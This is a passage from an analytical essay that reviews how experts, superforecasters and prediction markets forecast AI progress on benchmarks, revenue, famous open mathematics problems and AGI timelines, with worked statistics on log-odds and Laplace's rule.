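| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Experts 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
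| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |

Superforecasters' medians for FrontierMath were similar to the experts'.

The experts' first FrontierMath forecast was reasonable. The survey materials listed the record score as 19%, which rose to 29% in August. The median expert expected 31% by the end of the year and gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, so the result of 40.7% fell just inside the middle half of the forecast distribution.

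Nine months later the record stood at 94%. The median expert had given AI a 25% chance of beating 93% by the end of 2030. For the end of 2027, the middle half of the median expert's distribution ran from 38% to 70%. If that distribution was normal on the log-odds scale, it implied about a 0.5% chance of a score of 94% or more. AI reached that score 15 months before the end of 2027.

Participants who forecast high scores often cited earlier benchmarks, including MATH, and noted that mathematical answers are convenient for training because a program can check them. Those who forecast low scores thought that the fastest progress was over, that good mathematical data would run short, or that language models were the wrong kind of system for advanced mathematics.

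### A test with fifteen problems

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the forecasts of 14% and 33% for the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score the median expert had expected five years later. The institute acknowledged that experts were substantially underestimating progress.

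However, the test's hard section had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post, so each is worth 6.7 points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 53% would mean solving eight. When participants made their forecasts, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The problems also change over time, and the question counts the best score on any set, so one easy set can raise the record permanently.

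Luck still can't explain the whole miss. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time, and eight or more less than once in 1,000 attempts. The experts' forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but 33% and 53% are rough measurements, each with a standard error of about 12 or 13 percentage points.

### Time horizons, revenue and forecasting itself

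METR's 80% time horizon works like its 50% time horizon, except that the model has to succeed 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That one model accounted for most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of December.

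The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Eight hours is 1.2 doublings above 3.4, so at that rate the time horizon would reach that length in autumn 2027. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, which is consistent with their first forecast only if progress slows sharply. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. About $65 billion of the August total was Anthropic's. When customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic's figure would have to be 23% lower to bring the August total below the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion. The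 difference in accounting might therefore change the month in which revenue passed the forecast, but probably not the result in December.

Todd doesn't say when the superforecasters gave that figure, and the date affects how much growth it implied. In January, $90 billion meant tripling revenue within a year. By the end of March, when revenue was around $55 billion, it meant growth of only 64% in nine months. Even *AI 2027* forecast too little revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026.

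The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists the median forecasts as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The survey's results came out in February 2026, and by July the Forecasting Research Institute thought the best systems had probably matched superforecasters. The forecasts were for when AI would beat superforecasters, so none has been proven wrong yet.

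The meaning of a win is also debatable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new AI systems with superforecasters' answers from a single round in 2024. The two sides answered different questions, and the institute adjusts for this with a statistical method that becomes less reliable over time. Some superforecasters had raised the same point when giving their early dates. One added that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

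### When the starting figure is wrong

Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. This looks like another underestimate, but the size of the error depends on the figure participants saw.

The institute had told participants that AI assisted with 2% of American working hours in late 2024, based on an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues note that a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Participants' forecast was too low, even though it implied that the share would double from 2%. If the estimates are comparable, the share grew by only 39%. Had participants expected a doubling from 4.1%, they would have forecast 8.2%, which is too high.

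### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

The panel's medians only partly support this ranking. The public's median was furthest off on FrontierMath, but the superforecasters' median was about the same as the experts' on that benchmark and slightly higher on METR's time horizon. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, a much smaller difference than in the 2022 tournament. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers also gave similar forecasts, so recruiting more of any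 one group would probably not have corrected the medians.

The comparison with company leaders is even looser, because they seldom give resolution criteria for their predictions. In December 2024, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Todd's rule allows a prediction up to three times as long as promised, so Musk's could still count as a success if it came true in late 2027. The experts' forecasts had fixed dates and were judged without that extra time.

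Todd also reviewed his own rough projection to the end of 2026, published in March 2025, and judges that about three of its items were on track and three or four were too slow. On the panel he made five formal forecasts, which he calls rushed. For three of them, the outcome fell within his interval or looked likely to. These included his forecasts of a 6-hour time horizon and $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026. His other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

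One of Todd's two misses may be smaller than he suggests. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which would be 62 points below the September score. But the panel was asked only about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and 32% is almost the same as the experts' median for 2025. If his forecast was for 2025, it was about 9 points too low. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, 23% by the end of 2026, was clearly a bad miss, although it was well above the panel's average.

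Todd chose which questions to discuss. The Forecasting Research Institute had run nine surveys by June 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the last of them. The surveys had five or six questions each, or about 50 in total, and Todd gives numbers for only a handful. He also had a stake in the answer, since critics had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030.

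The timing of his review also makes the forecasts more likely to look too low. In October 2026, a forecast of the record score for December could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. The Metaculus questions that can resolve early in only one direction have a similar problem. Two of the questions he discusses, on the share of work done with AI and the first FrontierMath date, had fixed dates at the end of 2025, and the crowd was moderately too low on both. The institute does not seem to have published accuracy figures for the whole panel, which would answer most of these objections.

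Forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large effect on employment or total output by now, and he reports that there has been none. This was easy to predict, because such totals rarely change much in a year or two. It is also compatible with their large error on AI revenue, which is around a thousandth of the world economy by You and Bye's estimate. A forecaster could be wrong about that revenue by a factor of two and still be almost exactly right about output. Most of the panel's economic forecasts will not resolve for years. For example, the median expert expects American white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if its recent trend continued.

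### Why two points are sometimes worth ten

Todd gives a technical reason for his low benchmark forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. On a plain logarithmic scale this is exactly true, because both scores double. A plain logarithmic scale has no ceiling, though, and would eventually predict scores above 100%. Log-odds avoid this, and the two steps are still nearly equal:

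| Rise in score | Percentage points | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

This scale suits benchmarks because their problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a few are easy, a few are extremely hard and most lie in between. A weak system that improves steadily solves the few easy problems first. Its score then rises faster as it reaches the many problems of middling difficulty, and slows again when only the hardest remain. If the difficulties follow a suitable bell-shaped curve, the score plots as an S-shaped curve in percentages and a straight line in log-odds.

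A system that starts at 2% and gains one unit of log-odds every few months will score about 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75% and then 89%. A forecaster who extrapolates the first gain of three percentage points will expect 8% next instead of 13%, and the gap widens quickly after that.

### Where to start the line

Log-odds look like a way to correct low forecasts. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have used them to predict the FrontierMath record a year ahead. The record was then 40.7%, or −0.38 in log-odds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives 2% before o3 and 24% after it as possible starting points in late 2024.

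From 2%, which is −3.89 in log-odds, the gain over the year was 3.52. Another year at that pace leads to 3.14, or 96%. From 24%, which is −1.15, the gain was only 0.78, and another year leads to 0.40, or 60%. A third choice is the 19% that Epoch AI measured in April 2025, scaled up to a full year:

| Starting point | Log-odds forecast for the end of 2026 | Straight line in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
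| 2%, late 2024 | 96% | 79% |
| 24%, December 2024 | 60% | 57% |
| 19%, April 2025 | 76% | 71% |

The actual score of 94% by September was ahead of even the fastest of these lines. There was a good argument at the time against starting at 2%, though it looks like the obvious choice in hindsight. Much of the year's gain came from o3 in a single jump, and a cautious forecaster might well have refused to assume another. The choice of starting point changes the log-odds forecast by 36 points, while switching from percentage points to log-odds changes the forecast by between 3 and 17.

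The method would have done badly half a year earlier. Murphy and colleagues put the record at 1.03% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025, a gain of 3.1 units of log-odds in ten months. Extending that log-odds trend in the summer of 2025 would have given a forecast of about 77% for the end of the year, 36 points above the actual score. A straight line in percentage points would have given 34%, and the experts forecast 31%, both much closer to the actual score.

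The experts' larger mistake was to expect a slowdown. Their medians imply that the log-odds of the FrontierMath record would rise by about 0.9 a year until the end of 2025, then 0.5 a year until 2027 and 0.3 a year until 2030. In the first nine months of 2026 they rose by 3.1. Todd describes a similar error in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then followed the new trend. His approach was sensible at the time, since nobody could have known from the data which trend would continue.

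Some people did better by trusting the steeper trend lines. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) writes that the best AI forecasters took such graphs seriously even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. Nardo adds that their record is worse on politics, the economy and culture, where the same methods either don't apply or give wrong answers.

Even on benchmarks, scores eventually level off. Extending the trend line to 96% assumes that the answer key is correct for nearly every problem and that AI can find those answers. AI Digest's respondents reasoned from the same S-shaped curve when they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

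## Forecasts of AI solving famous open problems in mathematics

Forecasters can extrapolate from past scores on a benchmark, but a famous unsolved problem has only a record of failures. Before 2026, AI had never solved a top-tier mathematical problem, so forecasters had no earlier case to count. Most of them expected the first success in the 2030s or later. It came in September 2026, and AI solved an even more famous problem in November.

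Most of the forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By the end of 2024 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

### What AI solved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can speed up without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

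On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more open problems. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts, while Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites a count of 377 results. One of the problems was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof is correct after running it through several independent checking programs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks.

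### What forecasters had expected

In a December 2024 survey published by AI Impacts, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this rank. Todd gives their median date as about 2054. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years still implies a 2.3% chance each year, or about 4.5% by the end of 2026.

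LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to a similar question from a panel of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters, the public and every type of expert gave much the same answers.

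Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. The high forecasts were further from the median of 20% than the low ones, so the mean must have been higher. For example, if the four quarters of the panel averaged 5%, 15%, 35% and 70%, the mean would be about 31%.

Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were a year or a year and a half from solving one of the Millennium problems. They also pointed to AI's gold-level Olympiad scores and to the ease of checking mathematics by computer. Experts with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts and can take a whole career.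 One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

Many of the sceptics also relied on the prize's rule that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and an award. They evidently took the question to depend on the award. On that reading, the rule almost determines the forecast for 2027, because the solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, but it matters much less for 2030. A low forecast based on this rule is weak evidence of what the forecaster expected AI to be able to do.

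Forecasting websites have posted several questions about solving the Millennium Prize Problems. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* counts a solution by anyone, human or machine. isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether a human or an AI would solve the next one. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* is stricter, because the AI must produce the whole argument with no new mathematical ideas from people.

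| Question | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: anyone solves one before 2028 | By January 2025 | 58% |
| Manifold: AI solves one alone before 2030 | About July 2025 | 31% |
| isinlor: AI solves the next one | November 2025 | 38% |
| Metaculus: next one solved by anyone | November 2025 | Median September 2031 |
| Metaculus: Riemann hypothesis solved by anyone | November 2025 | Median December 2059 |

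The two Metaculus forecasts for a solution by anyone are hard to reconcile. The forecasters whose median date was 2031 gave a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028, while those on the other question gave a 58% chance of one by an even earlier deadline. The second group correctly favored a solution by its deadline, but its question had closed to new forecasts by January 2025, so the 58% is very unlikely to have reflected better information about AI.

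If who solves the next problem is unrelated to when it is solved, the later Metaculus figures imply about a 10% chance of an AI solution before October 2028 (38% × 25%) and a 19% chance by September 2031 (38% × 50%). These are almost exactly the LEAP panel's medians for 2027 and 2030. Somebody comparing the two crowds in late 2025 might have taken this agreement as confirmation, but both had the same public evidence and could easily share an error.

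Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He says he did not expect AI to do so well so soon on FrontierMath, and he thought hard problems with known answers would be much easier for AI than problems requiring new insight. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted such progress. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many prominent people make bold predictions about AI that one coming true is weak evidence of unusual foresight.

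### How far the crowds moved before the news

Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* closes at the end of 2027. Its price was 24% in about April 2025 and only 27% in about May 2026, but traders' opinion changed more than the small rise suggests, because the deadline was over a year closer. At a constant rate, 24% over 2.7 years means a chance of about 10% a year, and 27% over 1.6 years means about 18%, so traders had nearly doubled their estimate of the annual chance.

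By then they had better evidence about research mathematics than Olympiad results. In June 2026, publicly available AI systems attempted ten research-level problems from working mathematicians in a test called First Proof. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system solved six or seven.

Traders could not have followed the Navier–Stokes attempt, which was over within a week. OpenAI had begun training the model only on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The rumour was actually about a related problem on fluids without viscosity. The agents finished on 5 September. Traders could have anticipated the result only by judging well what the next model would be able to do.

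Forecasters had more warning about the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic published a new result on prime numbers that Claude had found while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. A result on Navier–Stokes followed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October and that human experts were able to work through the proof.

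*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters' median date for a proof moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 just before the proof, which was still almost nine years too late. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters seldom update their numbers, so by November they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035. Better-informed people were no more accurate. According to Häggström, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

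P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. After the proof, the chance on Kalshi that somebody will settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low.

A jump that large can be rational. The chance that both things happen, a Riemann proof in November and a solution to P versus NP before 2028, can't be more than 5% if the second alone has a 5% chance. For the second to reach 50% once the proof is known, the proof itself must have had a chance of at most 10%, because 5% divided by 10% is 50%. Going by the Metaculus median, most forecasters had given it much less than that. (Other mathematical news that week may also have contributed.)

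### A solution that may not count

Some of the forecasts may still resolve "no". Kalshi's market on the next Millennium Prize pays out only when the Clay Institute announces an award, and it excludes disproofs unless a contract explicitly allows them. OpenAI's result shows that smooth flow can break down, so traders could dispute whether it qualifies. The Riemann proof doesn't raise that problem, but the institute is withholding the prize money until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

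Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists the market's prices, apparently from about June 2026, as 3% for an award before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 33% before 2029. Under the two-year rule, an award before 2028 needed a solution published before 2026. No recognised solution had appeared, so the two lower prices should have been close to zero. An award before 2029 required a solution published by the end of 2026. If traders were overlooking the rule when they paid 13%, they were probably overlooking it at 33% too, so the 33% may be less prescient than it looks.

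It is also unclear whether the AI worked alone, as Manifold's condition requires. OpenAI's staff chose which statements each group of agents should try to prove, moved agents from one problem to another and used a program to pass the best ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Alpöge had also guided Claude towards the right setting before it made more progress than he had.

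### Three starting points

Many of LEAP's sceptics started from the record of the prize. One solution in the 24 years to the end of 2024 is a rate of 4.2% a year. Over the next three years this gives:

1 − (23/24)³ = 12%

That reference class counts solutions by people. AI had produced none in 24 years, so a forecast based only on that frequency would have been 0% for every future year. Anyone who had made that forecast would now have an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

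A forecaster could also start from benchmarks, on which AI was improving quickly. But a benchmark score becomes a forecast for a Millennium problem only with an assumption about how much harder the Millennium problem is. In September 2025 the FrontierMath record was 29%, or −0.9 in log-odds. Suppose that AI gains 2 units of log-odds a year, a rate within the range of its recent progress, and makes equal gains on much harder problems. The forecast for one particular Millennium problem then depends on how often an AI that solves half of FrontierMath would solve it:

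| Assumed chance for an AI that solves half of FrontierMath | Chance at the end of 2027 | Chance at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 56 | 43% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,100 | 4% | 94% |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0.2% | 43% |

In the middle row, for example, the gap in difficulty is 7 units. The problem starts at −7.9 and rises by 4.6 to −3.3 by the end of 2027, which is a probability of about 4%.

Nobody could have measured the assumed chance in 2025, and the forecast for 2027 varies more than two hundredfold depending on its value. For 2030, extrapolating the trend gives a probability well above the panel's 20% in every row. To reach 20%, a forecaster would have to assume a chance of about 1 in 66,000, or expect progress to slow, as the same panel did on FrontierMath.

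The forecast depends mostly on which of these starting points the forecaster chooses. Someone who starts from the prize record will say something near 12% for 2027, however much they know about fluid dynamics or language models, because later adjustments are usually small. Forecasters can blend the starting points, but they then have to choose the weights without past data to base them on. For example, putting 80% of the weight on the prize record and 20% on a version of the trend that gives 43% produces a forecast of 18%.

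### Laplace's rule for events never yet seen

The rule Grilo tested on Metaculus questions, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed, avoids a forecast of zero. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the rule gives it a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. For an event that has never happened, this is 1/(n + 2), so 24 years without an AI solution give a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%, for the next year.

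Laplace's rule of succession assumes that the event has the same unknown chance p every year and that, before seeing any data, the forecaster considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each such year makes high values of p less likely. After n such years, the density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the average value of p is 1/(n + 2).

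For a longer period, multiply the chances of continued failure. After n failures, the chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), then (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

Chance of at least one success in the next m years = m/(n + m + 1)

The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Three possible dates are 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave AI its name, 2000, when the Clay Institute set the prize, and the start of 2022, the year in which Minerva solved half of the MATH problems. Counting up to the end of 2024 gives:

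| Starting point | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI since 1956: none in 68 years | 4% | 8% | 19% |
| AI since 2000: none in 24 years | 11% | 19% | 39% |
| AI since 2022: none in 3 years | 43% | 60% | 80% |
| Anyone since 2000: one in 24 years, constant rate | 12% | 23% | 49% |
| LEAP experts' medians | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The panel's figures for 2027 and 2030 are within three points of both rows that start in 2000. Someone who knew the history of the prize but nothing about AI could have produced nearly the same numbers, though this doesn't prove that panel members reasoned that way.

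The rule's assumptions fit this case badly. It treats every annual probability of success as equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. Nobody would have accepted that estimate for AI in 1956. The rule also counts every year as a trial, but in most years since then nobody seriously tried to solve a Millennium problem with AI, so those years are weak evidence that an attempt would fail.

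The worst assumption is that the chance stays the same every year. Suppose AI's true chance of success was 0.1% in 2022, 0.5% in 2023, 2% in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 40% in 2026. AI would then have had a 97% chance of failing in all three years through 2024, so those failures would have been almost no evidence against an imminent success. The forecast from Laplace's rule would have fallen after each of those years, while the true chance was rising at least fourfold a year.

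### How many surprises count against a forecaster

Low forecasts for unprecedented feats are usually right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus forecasters whether this would happen before July 2025. The crowd gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. The year and a half in Hassabis's forecast also ended, in July 2026, without a solution. Around April 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%, and those traders were right too, because the proof came from Anthropic. People who now collect failed forecasts about mathematics seldom mention these cases.

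One event can't refute a forecast of 10%, since events with that forecast should happen one time in ten. But if the event happens, it favours a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by a factor of five. Each time such an event doesn't happen, the evidence favours the 10% forecast by a factor of 1.8 (90% divided by 50%), so it takes about three events that don't happen to offset one that does.

Given enough unrelated forecasts, counting how many of the feats happen can show whether the forecasts were too low. If forecasters correctly give each of ten feats a 10% chance, three or more will happen 7% of the time, and four or more only 1.3% of the time. Four out of ten would therefore be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. Six out of twenty would be about as strong, as would three out of ten if each forecast were 5%.

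The hundreds of results in OpenAI's October 2026 release can't count as hundreds of failed forecasts, because hardly anyone had published probabilities for the individual problems. One general improvement in AI probably led to both those results and the two famous proofs. That autumn's results together therefore count as one surprise, or perhaps two, when judging LEAP's 10% forecast.

The Metaculus forecast on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to excuse, because the crowd's median was still 2035 after it had seen the September and October results. Assuming a constant rate, that median implies about a 0.9% chance of a proof in any 40-day period. A forecaster who was sure of a proof within two years, but had no idea when, would have given about 5.5%. The proof was six times as likely under the two-year forecast, which is about as much evidence against the crowd's forecast as a single event provides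 against a 10% forecast when it happens.

Claude's forecast did worse than the crowd's. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer in which Claude gave a probability of 0.05% for a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later judged that its biggest mistake had been to overlook that somebody might be asking because the proof could already exist.

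## Questions about when general AI will arrive

People don't broadly agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most of what people can do, so nobody can yet score the many forecasts of when it will arrive. Metaculus has two questions on the subject, both from 2020, that use lists of tests to try to avoid this problem.

### Four tests and a model car

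Anthony (2020) posed the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Metaculus' stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, followed seven months later.

| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test (posing as a person) at the level of the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
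| Knowledge and language | The Winograd Schema Challenge, on what pronouns refer to | An average of at least 90% on MMLU |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | At least 90% on interview-level APPS programming problems, with one answer each |
| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent |

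Both questions require one unified system to pass all four tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* has a copy of the stronger question that also requires 75% on every MMLU subject, but the version saved in February 2026 by Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* does not.

The stronger question was still open in early December 2026, but the weaker one looks much closer to resolving. Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the weaker question's four tests as passed, leaving only the Atari game. He credited the passes to GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, so he had not shown that any single system could pass all four tests. The Turing test pass is also open to dispute, because Metaculus's administrators take the Loebner standard to require reasonably well-informed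 judges who try to expose the program, and they are harder to fool than casual users.

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The stronger Metaculus question can resolve on a developer's statement, but only a confident and credible one that a system meets the four listed criteria. It can also resolve on a demonstration, or on a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

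Critics of the stronger definition disagree about what is wrong with it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks it is too strict because it includes robotics. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that it is too lenient, though only 77 mana was traded, so the price is weak evidence. Both complaints could be right, because a system might do every office job but fail to assemble the model Ferrari, while another might pass that test and the exams but still be unable to do an ordinary job.

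### Six years of revisions

| Forecast made | Weaker question, median | Stronger question, median |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | 2032 | about 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
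| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| December 2026 | | April 2030 |

The October 2022 medians come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), and the 2023 medians come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The Decoder's headline overstates what the four tests measure. The figure of 2070 is approximate because it is based on the statement in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the median was 50 years away as recently as 2020.

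Both medians reversed direction along the way. The common description of this history as a fall from 50 years to about five omits those reversals, though it is roughly right for the stronger question. The weaker median moved 15 years later in about a year before it came down, so by 2023 it was six years earlier than before the rise and 21 years earlier than at its peak. The stronger median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025. It moved out to 2033 and then came back, reaching 15 April 2030 in December 2026, a net change of 11 days in 22 months.

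Some of this movement may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. In spring 2022, as the weaker median dropped, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 within a month. If none of the original 284 had changed their forecasts and all 70 newcomers had expected AGI sooner than nearly everyone else, the new median would have been the 177th forecast in order, which was the 107th of the original ones. The published date would have moved from the 50th percentile of the original forecasts to the 38th, and further if the site gave the newcomers extra weight for being recent.

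Asking the same people twice avoids this problem. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters on its LEAP panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is an impact comparable to that of electricity and level 9 to that of agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so opinion did shift in both groups, but by less than half a level.

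### Dates from 2027 to 2116

| Who, and when | What has to arrive | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | The stronger question's four tests | April 2030 |
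| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It counts a superhuman AI researcher as having arrived when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. The forecast for this milestone assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

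Sarma and colleagues report the researchers' two dates, which come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. They explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But firms seem unlikely to take most of a century to adopt machines that do every task better than their staff, so many respondents probably hadn't compared their two answers. Rewording the question without changing the definition also moves researchers' estimates by 10 to 15 years.

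Researchers' answers in an older survey depended on how the question was asked. Some gave the chance of reaching a milestone within a set number of years, and others gave the number of years until the chance would reach a set level. AI Impacts' *Atari early* describes the results for one milestone. Both groups gave a 50% chance within ten years. People who named years gave a 90% chance within 15 years, while people who named probabilities gave only 60% within 20. Asking for years fairly consistently produced earlier dates on other milestones too.

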